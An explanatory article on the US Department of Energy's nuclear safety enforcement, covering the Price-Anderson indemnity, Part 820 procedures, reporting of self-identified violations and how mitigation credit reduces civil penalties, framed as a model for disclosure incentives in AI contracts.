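# Credit for self-reported violations in nuclear safety enforcement, and its use in AI contracts

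## Why the Department of Energy fines the contractors it insures

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants, its national laboratories and the cleanup of sites contaminated during the Cold War. Contractors run most of these places. DOE can fine a contractor that breaks its nuclear safety rules, but it reduces the fine, sometimes to nothing, when the contractor finds the violation itself, reports it promptly and corrects it. This reduction, called mitigation credit, addresses a common problem in regulation, which is that the party that knows most about a failure often stands to lose by revealing it. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers that sell to governments are in a similar position when they find a dangerous capability or a safety failure in their own tests, and the DOE program offers more than thirty years of experience to learn from.

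The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) lists several kinds of contractors: for-profit companies working alone or in partnership, nonprofit organizations, universities, and their subcontractors and suppliers. A single contractor may operate an entire laboratory or production plant for the government. DOE therefore depends on outside organizations to handle plutonium and radioactive waste safely, and it also insures them against the consequences if they don't.

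### The indemnity and the motive for care

An accident at a nuclear site could produce claims far beyond the means of the firm running it. Congress addressed this in 1957 by passing the Price-Anderson Act, an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, DOE indemnifies its contractors, so the government pays if a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation makes a contractor liable to the public. The original cover was up to $500 million, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. By 2018 the limit for one incident inside the United States was about $13.7 billion. Courts cannot award more than this limit in total, so the contractor does not owe any excess. In 2024 Congress extended the authority to grant this cover to the end of 2065, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

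DOE's cover extends to anyone who might be legally liable for an incident, whether or not they have a contract with DOE. The example in the 1957 Senate hearings was an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. The cover applies even when the incident results from gross negligence or willful misconduct. It has only three exclusions: workers' compensation claims, acts of war, and damage to property at the site that was being used in the activity concerned. Contractors pay no premium, because DOE insures itself and pays claims as they arise.

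Such claims can be large even when little material escapes. In May 2019, a subcontractor to the operator of Los Alamos National Laboratory accidentally breached a sealed cesium-137 source at the University of Washington. At most 1.25 curies escaped, but more than 200 researchers and staff had to move. The incident cost about $150 million in total and triggered the indemnity.

Insurance of this kind removes one reason to be careful. An uninsured operator considering a precaution has to weigh its cost against the damages it might avoid and the likelihood of an accident. An indemnified operator can ignore damages to the public. It still risks its contract, its reputation and the health of its staff, but it no longer bears the largest potential loss. A commercial insurer could restore some of the incentive by charging careless clients more or by refusing to cover gross negligence, but Price-Anderson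 coverage does neither.

The Department of Energy (DOE) disputes this. In its 2023 report, it told Congress that the indemnity strengthens contractors' motivation to work safely, for two main reasons. Without cover, the best contractors might refuse the work, leaving DOE with worse ones, and every contractor that accepts the cover also becomes subject to DOE's safety rules and fines. The first reason concerns which contractors take the work and does little to show how careful they will be once they have it. The second is an argument for the fines. Together, the reasons support the view that indemnity plus enforcement can be safe, which is different from DOE's claim that the indemnity itself strengthens motivation.

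DOE argues more convincingly elsewhere in the same report that ending the indemnity would not put all the risk back on contractors. DOE would probably still reimburse them for whatever insurance they could buy, and perhaps for some of the damages they paid, since these may count as allowable costs under their contracts. Little insurance is available, however. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool believed to be the only US source of such cover, has routinely declined requests to insure DOE contractors. In 1998 it estimated that any policy it did write would cover at most $200 million, about 2 percent of the indemnity at the time. Contractors would therefore still need another incentive to take care.

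### Fines as a condition of cover

Before 1988 DOE had few ways to make its contractors follow safety rules. In 1980 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the uranium enrichment plants. Its report, *Department of Energy's Safety and Health Program at Uranium Enrichment Plants*, found that the local DOE office could influence a contractor's safety performance only by threatening to end the contract or not renew it. That threat gave the contractor no immediate reason to fix a particular violation, and DOE's interest in production could override it. GAO thought fines would strengthen the program if they were nonreimbursable, meaning that the contractor could not bill them back to the government.

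In the Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988, Congress raised the indemnity for Department of Energy (DOE) contractors from $500 million to $9.43 billion and made it mandatory in every DOE contract that carries a risk of a nuclear incident. In return, contractors became liable to civil penalties. The preamble to the DOE's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993) describes the penalties as a condition of renewed indemnification and as part of a "carrot and stick" approach that also included money for good performance.

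Section 234A of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2282a) sets civil penalties for anyone who has signed an indemnity agreement with DOE, and for that party's subcontractors and suppliers, so liability for fines depends on the insurance. The statutory maximum was originally $100,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled it. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Under a companion provision, contractors' employees can face criminal fines and imprisonment for knowing and willful violations. DOE refers those cases to the Department of Justice.

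These fines are small compared with the liability that the government took over. At the 1988 rate, the maximum fine for a violation lasting a full year was $36.5 million, less than half of one percent of the new indemnity. The fines could never fully restore the financial motive that the indemnity removed. But DOE can impose them for a missing procedure or an unqualified piece of equipment before anyone is hurt, whereas damages become payable only after an accident has hurt someone. DOE can therefore reward a contractor for reporting a problem while it is still cheap to fix.

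Section 234A also gives the Secretary of Energy the power on which mitigation credit depends, which is to "compromise, modify or remit" a penalty, with or without conditions. In setting the amount, the Secretary must consider the gravity of the violation, the violator's history and culpability, its ability to pay and other matters "as justice may require". DOE used this discretion to create a discount for self-reporting, which Congress had not prescribed.

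### From the notice of inquiry to Part 820

DOE took five years to turn the statute into a working procedure. In September 1989 it published a notice of inquiry asking for comments on a framework partly adapted from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses commercial reactors. A formal proposal followed in December 1991 and drew comments from 17 sources, mostly contractors and their lawyers. DOE issued a clarification in May 1992 and the final rules on August 17, 1993. The rules took effect that September as Part 820 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 820).

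Contractors objected to the NRC model, arguing that they deserved more lenient treatment than commercial reactor owners. They said a reactor owner earns money by keeping the plant running and may be tempted to break a rule to do so, while a DOE contractor has no such income at stake and therefore no economic reason to break the rules. The Department of Energy replied that many contracts pay an award fee, an extra sum for meeting performance targets, and that production targets could be reason enough to keep working in violation of a requirement. It also said it could adjust penalties to reflect the differences between its contractors and NRC licensees.

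DOE seems to have had the stronger argument, because even a contractor that doesn't own the plant can face pressure to put production ahead of safety. A dozen years earlier, GAO's *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1981) had pointed out that the same contractors were responsible for both safety and production, and that safety often had to compete with program goals.

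The other dispute was about scope. Contractors worried that "nuclear safety" was too vague for them to know what might bring a fine. DOE responded by limiting fines to violations of its published regulations, violations of compliance orders (binding instructions from the Secretary), and failures to follow programs or plans that a regulation or order explicitly requires. One commenter wanted the rules confined to the direct control of radiation. DOE refused, reasoning that bad records or weak quality assurance may endanger nobody immediately but can contribute to an accident.

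### The rules and the offices that enforce them

Part 820 is mainly procedural. Most of the substantive duties come from Part 830, on nuclear safety management, and Part 835, on protecting workers from radiation. GAO (1999) told Congress that, more than a decade after the amendments, enforceable rules covered only radiation protection and quality assurance, two of the eleven safety areas DOE had originally proposed.

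Part 820 contains some duties of its own. Information that contractors give DOE about nuclear activities must be complete and accurate in all material respects, and nobody involved in those activities may conceal or destroy information about a violation. Retaliation against an employee who raises a nuclear safety concern can be a violation. In 2019 Congress added whistleblower protection to section 234A.

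The department has two similar programs. Part 824 covers the security of classified information, and Part 851 covers ordinary worker safety and health, such as protection from falls and electric shock. Each has its own statute. The worker safety statute allows contract penalties as well as civil penalties and sets rules for coordinating the two.

DOE's Office of Enforcement runs all three programs. According to DOE's *Safety and Security Enforcement Process Overview* (2021), the office is part of the Office of Enterprise Assessments and consults the managers responsible for each site, but decides independently when to act. This independence matters because those managers have schedules and budgets to keep.

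For contractors of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous DOE agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, the enforcement director investigates and makes a recommendation. The NNSA Administrator then issues any subpoenas and notices of violation. A notice of violation is DOE's formal finding that a contractor broke a rule, with or without a fine. A separate official enforces the rules for naval nuclear propulsion.

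### Universities and other nonprofits

Not every contractor was originally exposed to fines. The 1988 Act exempted seven named institutions for their work at particular laboratories:

| Institution | Laboratories |
|---|---|
| University of Chicago | Argonne |
| University of California | Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley |
| American Telephone and Telegraph and its subsidiaries | Sandia |
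| Universities Research Association | Fermi |
| Princeton University | Princeton Plasma Physics |
| Associated Universities | Brookhaven |
| Battelle Memorial Institute | Pacific Northwest |

The exemption also covered their subcontractors and suppliers on those contracts. Congress let DOE decide whether to cancel fines automatically for other nonprofit educational institutions, and DOE chose to do so.

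DOE continued to issue notices of violation to exempt institutions because these laboratories did some of its most important nuclear research and compliance mattered no less there than elsewhere, according to the enforcement policy attached to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993). Even without a fine, the contractor normally has to answer the notice in writing and describe its corrective steps. The documents go into a docket that the public can inspect, subject to restrictions on classified and confidential material.

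GAO's 1999 report, *Department of Energy Should Strengthen Its Enforcement Program*, stated that the exemption had spared nonprofit contractors about $600,000 of the $1.8 million in penalties assessed. DOE wanted to keep the exemption and even widen it. GAO asked Congress to consider ending it, noting that contract mechanisms had fallen short on safety and that other regulators collected penalties from nonprofits.

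Congress sided with GAO in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. It repealed the list of seven and the provision for automatic cancellation, and replaced them with a cap on penalties. Under the current U.S. Code, the civil penalties that a not-for-profit contractor, subcontractor or supplier pays may not exceed the fees paid within a one-year period under the contract where the violation occurred. DOE's regulation uses the government fiscal year as that period. An institution that worked for no fee therefore still could not be made to pay.

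The change applies only to contracts made on or after August 8, 2005, and the old exemptions still apply to violations under earlier contracts. One paragraph of DOE's enforcement policy can mislead because it still describes the exemptions as though they were generally in force. Section 820.20 of the regulation gives the correct dates.

### What the enforcement policy is meant to achieve

The Department of Energy (DOE) defines a noncompliance as a condition that does not meet a DOE regulatory requirement. It need not have caused harm, and many minor ones never lead to a notice of violation. Self-identification means that the contractor discovered the noncompliance through its own checks, before an accident or an outsider exposed it. Self-reporting means that the contractor disclosed it to DOE, either through a voluntary database called the Noncompliance Tracking System or, for lesser matters,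 by recording it in an internal system that DOE can consult. A contractor can do one without the other, by reporting a violation that DOE's inspectors have already pointed out or by finding one and not reporting it.

In its enforcement policy, DOE says "the single most important goal" of enforcement is for contractors to identify and report problems early, then correct them promptly. It adds that it does not collect penalties to raise money for the Treasury.

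DOE reasons that contractors are best placed to find problems and will almost always know of them before it does. If they stay silent, DOE may learn of a deficiency only at a later inspection or after an incident. Early reports also let DOE warn other sites where the same thing could go wrong. DOE offers no figures to show that contractors know first, but the claim is plausible because they operate the equipment every day. They will find problems first only if they are looking, so DOE expects each contractor to maintain an internal compliance program. It treats a violation that the contractor should have known about much like one the contractor knew about and failed to disclose.

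The policy offers "substantial incentive" for contractors to meet these expectations, and lets DOE waive the fine entirely when they identify, report and correct a violation promptly and effectively. But the policy is guidance, and DOE reserves the right to depart from it in particular cases, so a contractor that comes forward can expect leniency but is not legally entitled to it.

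## From a discovered violation to DOE's decision

Suppose a contractor runs a building where technicians handle plutonium. Fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so a leak draws air in instead of letting radioactive dust out. The building's safety documents require a test of the fans every twelve months. In early March, one of the contractor's own auditors checks the test records and finds a violation, because the last test was fourteen months ago. The fans are running normally, and nobody has inhaled radioactive dust.

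This counts as self-identification. In its process overview, DOE sets contractors the goal of already knowing about and addressing any significant problem that an outside organization might reveal. DOE gives a trend in the maintenance data, or a gap that a supervisor notices during ordinary work, the same standing as a finding from a formal audit. If someone had noticed the missed test only after the fans failed and contaminated a corridor, the contractor would usually get no credit for discovery.

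### Screening the finding

The auditor's finding goes to the contractor's enforcement coordinator, the employee who deals with DOE's Office of Enforcement. The coordinator screens it, which means deciding whether the problem breaks an enforceable rule. Many problems don't. DOE's *Safety and Security Enforcement Coordinator Handbook* (2021), the main guide to this work, recommends screening a wide range of material, including injury reports, operations logs, employee concerns and subcontractors' deficiency reports.

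Missing the fan test is clearly a noncompliance, even though the fans work, because the test is one of the building's technical safety requirements. These are the binding limits, controls and tests under which a nuclear facility operates.

A coordinator could still get this wrong by treating the matter as over once a technician has run the test, perhaps the same afternoon, and the fans have passed. DOE has seen contractors screen out problems for this reason. It has also seen some wrongly assume that the quality assurance rules covered only physical work, such as turning a valve, and so apply no planning or hazard controls to inspections and evaluations. In some of these cases, workers met unexpected conditions and were exposed to radiation.

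### The reporting thresholds

The coordinator next decides where to record the noncompliance. The Noncompliance Tracking System (NTS) is for the more significant ones. For nuclear safety, the Department of Energy's handbook sets these thresholds:

| Category | Noncompliances to report in the NTS |
|---|---|
| Emergencies | Those associated with an operational emergency, an alert, or a site area or general emergency |
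| Fires and explosions | A fire inside primary confinement or containment, any fire in a nuclear facility, or an unplanned explosion that disrupts normal operations |
| Safety basis | Violation of a technical safety requirement or of a hazard control in the facility's safety analysis; more radioactive material than the facility's approval allows; a confirmed situation outside the approved safety analysis |
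| Criticality (an uncontrolled chain reaction) | A criticality accident, the loss of one or more controls against it, or the absence of any documented controls |
| Facility status | Degradation that prevents the most important class of safety equipment from working when needed; activation of such equipment; a formal shutdown for safety reasons |
| Releases and contamination | A radionuclide release; off-site material above DOE limits; off-site contamination above 100 times the listed surface values; loss of material above 100 times the listed quantity; contamination of people or clothing |
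| Radiation exposure | A dose above DOE limits, an unmonitored exposure, or a single exposure above set thresholds |
| Nuclear explosives | Damage to an explosive, introduction of electrical energy, compromise of a safety feature, inadvertent substitution, or violation of a safety rule |
| Near misses | Those associated with a near miss |
| Programmatic problems | A weakness in management controls broad enough to need broad corrective action |
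| Repetitive problems | Two or more related noncompliances in substantially similar work, places, equipment or people |
| Intentional violations | Willful noncompliance or misrepresentation, including falsified records |
| Retaliation | A substantiated reprisal against a worker who raised a nuclear safety issue |

An event on this list, such as a fire in a nuclear facility, needs an NTS report only if someone broke a rule. Contractors should also consider reporting any significant noncompliance that isn't on the list but could cause radiological harm. Worker safety has a similar list, which includes deaths, serious injuries and conditions that could cause them.

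The missed fan test belongs in the safety basis row, so the coordinator should report it. If the contractor's quality assurance program alone had required the test, missing it might still be a noncompliance, but a single lapse would fall below every reporting threshold and go into the contractor's own tracking system.

### The first report

DOE generally considers an NTS report prompt if it arrives within 20 calendar days after the contractor determines that a noncompliance exists. If the coordinator reaches that conclusion on March 5, the report is due by March 25.

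The first report can be short because DOE doesn't expect a finished investigation, and the contractor can add information as it learns more. DOE also doesn't issue a notice of violation based solely on an initial description. This makes early reporting less risky, since a contractor that had to explain everything at once would have a reason to wait for its lawyers and engineers. The report should cover every noncompliance connected with the problem, including the less important ones. According to DOE's handbook, contractors should not decide whether to report solely by judging the problem's significance or guessing whether DOE will investigate.

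Noncompliances below the NTS reporting threshold can earn the same credit without an NTS report. For enforcement purposes, DOE treats an entry in the contractor's own system as formal reporting, but only if DOE has access to the system and the entry identifies the problem as a noncompliance. The entry should also state which rule is concerned and how the problem came to light, and the system should let DOE and the contractor retrieve such entries and look for trends. An ordinary maintenance ticket reading "fan test late, now done" would not meet this standard.

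Under DOE's enforcement policy, the contractor can lose this credit if it mischaracterized the significance of the problem. The Office of Enforcement can also act later if the contractor fails to correct the problem or should have reported it in the NTS. Within these limits, local tracking spares the contractor and DOE a formal report on every small lapse.

### Finding the cause and similar cases

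Besides running the overdue test, the contractor has to find out why nobody ran it on time, whether other tests are late, and why its checks didn't reveal the missed test for two months. Under DOE's guideline, the contractor should usually investigate the noncompliance, analyze its causes and develop corrective actions within 45 calendar days of identifying it, or by April 19 in the example. DOE accepts that significant events with broad deficiencies may need more than 45 days. Carrying out the corrective actions may also take longer.

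DOE most often faults causal analyses for stopping too early. A contractor might conclude that the maintenance planner failed to follow the procedure, and send the planner for retraining, without asking why it happened. If the contractor had given the fans new equipment numbers during an upgrade, and the scheduling software had dropped every test linked to the old numbers, retraining the planner would not fix the problem. In other cases the cause may be pressure to meet a schedule, or a supervisor whose instructions differ from the written rules, and the contractor may need to interview workers privately to find out.

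DOE calls the search for similar cases an extent-of-condition review. It should look for the same problem in other places and for other effects of the same cause. DOE warns against relying on a search of old incident reports. Such a search can show whether the problem has happened before, but it won't find a test that is overdue today. The contractor in the example would need to compare required tests with test records across its buildings. If the contractor found six more missing tests, its isolated lapse would become a programmatic problem, and it should update the NTS report.

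A thorough search can make a contractor's own case look worse, so DOE counts the quality of the search in the contractor's favor when it considers corrective action. A narrow search may also leave the other six tests for a DOE inspector to find.

The scale of the response depends on the problem, and not every NTS report needs a full root cause analysis. For the fans, a sensible plan would include repairing the software, restoring the missing tests and checking several months later that they were being done on time. When the work is finished, the contractor marks the report as completed, and DOE's local office verifies the work. If something is missing, the local office sends the report back. Otherwise it recommends closure, and the Office of Enforcement reviews the file and closes the report.

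### What a contractor must report anyway

Reporting to the NTS is voluntary, but DOE's occurrence reporting order requires contractors to report many accidents and unsafe conditions in a separate database, the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System. Most of the thresholds in the table come from that order's categories. One of those categories is violation of a technical safety requirement, so the contractor in the example would normally have to file an occurrence report with DOE on the missed test, whether or not it also reported the test to the NTS.

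Reporting to the NTS is less voluntary than it sounds, because DOE's enforcement staff read occurrence reports. A contractor that filed an occurrence report but no NTS report would reveal the event but give up credit for reporting the violation behind it. The choice matters more for problems without an event, such as a pattern of small lapses across several buildings. Only someone who puts the records together will see the pattern, and that person usually works for the contractor.

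The U.S. Department of Energy's *Environment, Safety and Health Reporting* (2025) also adds to mandatory reporting by requiring timely and accurate information on events at nuclear facilities that the department's Office of Nuclear Energy authorizes.

Contractors must also report serious security incidents. They report the loss, theft, compromise or suspected compromise of classified material in the Safeguards and Security Information Management System, a classified database. A contractor that breaks a security procedure may use a locally approved system instead if documented evidence suggests that no compromise occurred or that one is unlikely. Contractors may also use the classified database to voluntarily report weaknesses from their own security assessments.

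Section 820.11 requires information given to DOE about nuclear activities to be complete and accurate, whether the report is voluntary or mandatory. It also covers records that a contractor maintains for DOE, so it applies to the fan test records even if the contractor never sends them to DOE. An honest mistake in a record is a noncompliance, which the contractor should consider reporting to the NTS. If a technician had signed for a test that never took place, the false record would warrant an NTS report however minor the test, and the contractor should also consider telling DOE's Inspector General.

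Retaliation has a special timing rule. The contractor should report it within 20 days of the first authoritative decision that it occurred. That decision may come from the contractor's own employee concerns program. A contractor that waits for the end of an appeal loses any credit for prompt reporting.

### How DOE decides whether to investigate

Each NTS report goes to an enforcement officer, who checks whether the facts suggest a violation and how significant it may be. The officer may talk to the contractor and to DOE's local staff, or ask for the causal analysis. If the officer recommends no further action and the office agrees, DOE only tracks the report until it is closed.

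The Office of Enforcement generally investigates only noncompliances that are substantially more significant than most of those it sees. In nuclear safety, it considers the harm that occurred or could have occurred, then the condition of the protections, including barriers that prevent an accident and features that protect workers and the public if one happens. A missed test on working fans would probably rank low in significance, but the same missed test would rank much higher if the fans had been unable to run and the building had no other way to contain dust.

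DOE usually issues a prompt notice of investigation when a case involves a death, a radiation dose above the legal limit, an accidental chain reaction, a willful violation that puts safety at risk, substantiated retaliation, or a significant repeat of a violation that led to earlier enforcement. It may also investigate a less serious case, depending on whether managers knew, how long the problem lasted, whether DOE had warned the contractor, who discovered the problem, how quickly the contractor reported and responded, and the contractor's safety record. The contractor's conduct therefore affects whether it faces an investigation, before DOE calculates any fine.

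A contractor that doesn't report a violation risks DOE learning of it anyway, because enforcement officers have many other sources. They read DOE inspection reports, injury records, news coverage, inquiries from Congress and the findings of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at DOE's defense nuclear sites. Workers and union officials can bring allegations directly, and anyone may ask DOE, anonymously if they wish, to investigate a nuclear safety matter. A technician who knows about the missed fan test can therefore disclose it even if the managers prefer not to.

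### What an investigation involves

DOE's schedule allows 60 calendar days from discovery to decide whether to investigate, 150 days from the notice to complete the investigation, and another 150 to reach an outcome, for a total of 360 days. The enforcement director can change these guidelines.

In the notice of investigation, DOE tells the contractor what it intends to examine and requires the contractor to record the costs of the case separately. DOE posts the notice on its website until the investigation ends. Investigators then request documents, inspect work areas and interview employees, almost always without the contractor's lawyers present. They usually write a report, which DOE sends to the contractor but does not publish. DOE often then holds a closed enforcement conference, where the contractor's senior managers can correct factual errors, describe their repairs and argue for a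 lighter outcome.

The burden of an investigation is large enough that contractors have written advice for one another. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG, 2018) compiled lessons to help its members with the logistics of preparing for and taking part in one.

### How a case ends

| Outcome | Finding of a violation | Money | Public document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of the report | No | None | No |
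| Advisory note | No | None | No |
| Enforcement letter | No | None | Yes |
| Consent order or settlement agreement | Not required | Usually a payment | Yes |
| Notice of violation | Yes, preliminary at first | Often a civil penalty | Yes |

An advisory note is an email from the enforcement director to the manager of DOE's local office. The director uses it to point out a possible improvement, such as a better causal analysis, and the manager decides how to pass this on to the contractor.

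An enforcement letter is more serious, though it imposes no requirement or fine. DOE usually sends one to warn a contractor about a weakness that could lead to a notice of violation if it continues. DOE can also send one to recognize a good discovery or response, so that other sites can learn from it. The Office of Enforcement thinks DOE's contract managers should not penalize a contractor merely for receiving a letter, although they may act on the problem it describes.

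A settlement is a consent order in nuclear and worker safety cases and a settlement agreement in security cases. The contractor does not have to admit a violation, but it usually pays and commits to specific corrections. DOE can still issue a notice of violation if the contractor breaks those commitments or gave false information. DOE settles early only if it has confidence in the contractor's investigation and in the contractor's record of finding and reporting problems. Good conduct that begins only after an accident is not enough, although it may reduce a fine.

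DOE will generally refuse to settle cases involving death or serious physical harm, excessive radiation exposure, willful violations, retaliation or repeated violations. It will also generally refuse if the contractor's response needed significant attention from DOE.

DOE first issues a preliminary notice of violation, which states the rule, the facts and any proposed fine. In nuclear safety cases the contractor has 30 calendar days to respond. If it doesn't contest the notice, the notice becomes a final order. If it does, DOE can withdraw some or all of the findings or issue a final notice. Contractors rarely appeal, but when a final notice carries a fine, they can go to court or challenge the notice before an administrative law judge, where DOE has to prove the violation and justify the amount.

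DOE can also issue two kinds of orders in special situations. A special report order requires the contractor to provide specific information about a nuclear safety problem. The Secretary of Energy can issue a compliance order, generally when a serious and immediate problem persists despite DOE's repeated attempts to have it corrected.

Holman and Miller, in *Fall EFCOG Joint QA/ISM/CAS Meeting*, report that eight of the 15 enforcement cases closed in fiscal year 2024 ended in preliminary notices of violation, the most common outcome. Five ended in enforcement letters and two in settlements or consent orders.

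### When DOE declines to pursue a violation

For a contractor that has found its own violation, the best result is that DOE leaves the correction to the contractor and starts no proceeding. According to the Department of Energy's overview, such a decision generally depends on meeting all of these criteria:

- The contractor found the noncompliance before an event revealed it, and promptly reported it in the NTS, the security database or its own tracking system, as the thresholds require.
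- The violation was not willful.
- It did not repeat an earlier violation whose correction should have prevented it.
- The contractor promptly began to correct the condition.
- It has taken, or committed to, comprehensive corrective action.
- It has shown that its processes for finding, characterizing, correcting and reporting noncompliances are effective and transparent.
- The noncompliance is neither serious nor potentially serious.

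The fan case could meet all seven criteria. If an audit two years earlier had found the same missing test, the case would probably fail the third. A false signature would raise the question of whether the violation was willful.

DOE can also be lenient with a new contractor that finds a problem left by its predecessor soon after taking over a site. It generally won't pursue the new contractor if the handover review could not reasonably have found the problem and the contractor reports and corrects it properly. Serious accidents are an exception. The old contractor remains liable for violations that occurred during its own contract.

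Avoiding an investigation may be worth more to a contractor than a lower fine, because the contractor may have to pay for the proceedings itself. Federal law generally stops a contractor from charging the government for investigation costs when the case ends in a monetary penalty. Under a settlement, DOE can agree to reimburse up to 80 percent of those costs, but it considers this only if the contractor met strict conditions, including asking to settle within 30 days of the notice of investigation and having no similar enforcement problem in the previous two years. A contracting officer must also find the costs allowable.

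Suppose an investigation costs a contractor $400,000 and the full fine would be $200,000. If DOE halves the fine, the contractor saves $100,000 but still pays $500,000 in total. If the contractor instead settles for $100,000 and recovers the maximum share of its investigation costs, it pays $180,000. If there is no investigation, it pays neither the fine nor the investigation costs. These figures are invented, but any reduction that leaves some fine in place also leaves the contractor with its investigation costs. The rule against reimbursing those costs does not apply to the cost of repairing the underlying problem, because the contractor would have had to do that work anyway.

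The last criterion limits this reward. A contractor that discovers a serious violation can hope for a settlement or a smaller fine but has little reason to expect DOE to drop the case. The limit is reasonable, because letting a contractor escape all formal action after endangering the public would weaken deterrence. But it makes the reward for disclosure least certain for the violations DOE most needs to hear about. It could also apply widely, since many failures at a plutonium facility could be described as "potentially serious".

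### Where the process depends on judgment

Contractors classify their own problems, and they have an interest in classifying them as minor. An item in the local system draws less attention than an NTS report and still counts as reported. The penalty for mischaracterization discourages this, but it applies only if DOE finds out. As one check, DOE's local enforcement coordinators periodically review what contractors track locally and tell the Office of Enforcement about items that seem to meet the NTS criteria but that the contractor declined to report to the NTS. These reviews depend on the quality of the entries, and they can't reveal a problem that was screened out before anyone marked it as a noncompliance.

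The Office of Enforcement also reviews contractors' screening and reporting systems, which gives it some idea of how far to trust their reports. But it does this at a contractor's request, and those with the weakest systems may be the least likely to ask. A review usually takes two or three people two or three days, and the contractor may ignore the recommendations.

Some reporting thresholds leave more room for judgment than others. An honest measurement settles whether contamination exceeds 100 times the listed value, but it is harder to determine whether a problem is programmatic. The Department of Energy's handbook treats management's decision that broad corrective action is needed as a sign that it is. A manager who chooses a narrow repair can therefore avoid the label that would call for an NTS report, but the contractor then risks losing credit for its corrective action if DOE later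 decides the repair was inadequate.

Slow screening can also delay the reporting deadline, because its 20 days begin only when the contractor determines that a noncompliance exists. DOE closed this gap for retaliation cases by starting the clock at the first authoritative decision. A missed test has no such outside decision to start the clock, but DOE can still consider how long screening took when it judges the contractor's response.

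The enforcement director keeps discretion over enforcement even when a contractor meets all seven criteria. Contractors could rely more easily on a firm promise of leniency, but it would let a careless contractor avoid enforcement repeatedly by filing a report after each failure. DOE therefore considers a contractor's past conduct and how well it fixed the problem.

DOE could reduce the uncertainty by showing how it has used its discretion before. When it issues a notice of violation, it explains in the accompanying letter how it treated the mitigating factors, but it publishes no such explanation when it closes an NTS report without action. A contractor deciding whether to report can therefore study the cases in which disclosure failed to prevent a penalty, but has much less public evidence about those in which it succeeded.

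## How the fine is calculated and reduced

DOE calculates a contractor's fine in two stages. It first rates how serious the violation was, which sets the base civil penalty. It then raises or lowers that amount according to how the contractor found, reported and corrected the problem. DOE applies mitigation credit in the second stage, but the severity rating can change the fine just as much.

### Severity levels and base penalties

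The Department of Energy (DOE) sorts nuclear safety violations into three severity levels. Its enforcement policy in the Code of Federal Regulations sets the base penalty for each level as a percentage of the maximum for one violation on one day. DOE's *Civil Penalty Tables* give the amounts in dollars.

| Severity level | Kind of violation | Share of the maximum | Base penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
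| I | Actual harm, or a high potential for harm, to the safety of workers or the public | 100% | $262,000 |
| II | Significant inattention or carelessness that could lead to harm if uncorrected | 50% | $131,000 |
| III | Less serious, but could lead to a more serious concern if uncorrected | 10% | $26,200 |

These amounts took effect on December 27, 2024, and were still current in July 2026. The exact legal maximum is $262,614, which DOE rounds down to the nearest $1,000. DOE may use the amount in force when it assesses the fine, even for an older violation. A Level II violation from 2021, when the base was $108,000, can therefore cost $131,000 today. The security and worker safety programs have lower maximums of $187,000 and $121,000.

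Isolated minor violations fall below these levels. DOE can combine several related ones into one Level III violation if they are found together or recur after a warning.

DOE normally proposes fines for Level I and II violations. It fines a Level III violation only if the contractor should have prevented it by correcting an earlier, similar one. The missed fan test described earlier would probably rate no higher than Level III because the fans were working. The contractor would therefore be unlikely to pay a fine, even without any credit. If the fans had been unable to run for weeks and nobody had noticed, DOE could reasonably rate the violation Level II.

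The rating also depends on the contractor's conduct. Gross negligence, deception, willfulness or the involvement of a senior manager can raise it. A lack of management involvement does not lower it, because DOE doesn't want to give managers a reason to stay away from the work. DOE also considers how long the violation lasted, whether the contractor had a warning, how it performed in the past and whether there were several examples of the same problem.

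Some of these facts can count against a contractor twice. For example, an ignored warning may raise the severity level and also reduce the credit for discovery. The higher severity can matter more, since moving a violation from Level III to Level II multiplies the base penalty by five, while losing the whole reporting credit adds only half the base penalty.

### The calculation

The rules for adjusting the base penalty come to this:

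Fine = days cited × the lesser of M and B(1 − r − c)

M is the legal maximum fine for one violation on one day, and B is the base penalty for the violation's severity level. The reporting credit, r, ranges from 0 to 0.5. The corrective-action adjustment, c, ranges from −0.5 for a slow or barely acceptable correction to 0.5 for a prompt and very extensive one. No adjustment can raise the fine above M.

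This formula, which DOE does not publish, summarizes rules that leave most of the numbers to DOE's judgment. DOE's process overview calls the adjustment factors discretionary, and its enforcement policy warns against treating the rules as a "cookbook". DOE can choose values between the extremes, cite a single day of a violation that lasted for months, or waive the resulting fine.

Suppose DOE finds a Level II violation in the plutonium building and cites it for one day. The base penalty is $131,000. If the contractor earns both credits in full, the fine is $131,000 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.5), or zero. If it corrects the problem very well but earns no reporting credit, it pays half, or $65,500. If it earns no reporting credit and its correction is poor, c becomes −0.5 and the fine rises to $196,500. If DOE cited ten days instead of one, that last fine would be $1,965,000.

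The same calculation for one day at each severity level gives these results:

| Contractor's conduct | r | c | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for reporting and correction | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full credit for reporting only | 0.5 | 0 | $131,000 | $65,500 | $13,100 |
| Full credit for correction only | 0 | 0.5 | $131,000 | $65,500 | $13,100 |
| No adjustment | 0 | 0 | $262,000 | $131,000 | $26,200 |
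| Full credit for reporting, poor correction | 0.5 | −0.5 | $262,000 | $131,000 | $26,200 |
| No credit for reporting, poor correction | 0 | −0.5 | $262,000 | $196,500 | $39,300 |

Reporting can therefore remove at most half of the base penalty. To reduce the fine to zero through these adjustments, the contractor must also earn the full credit for corrective action. A contractor that reports promptly but corrects the problem badly can still owe the full base penalty.

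Because of the legal maximum, reporting a Level I violation, the most serious class, does not lower the fine if the contractor corrects the problem poorly. Without reporting credit, the poor correction would bring the fine to $393,000, but the maximum limits it to $262,000. With full reporting credit and the same poor correction, the fine is also $262,000. At Level II, reporting would save the contractor $65,500. DOE could avoid equal fines at Level I by citing more days of violation for a contractor that did not report.

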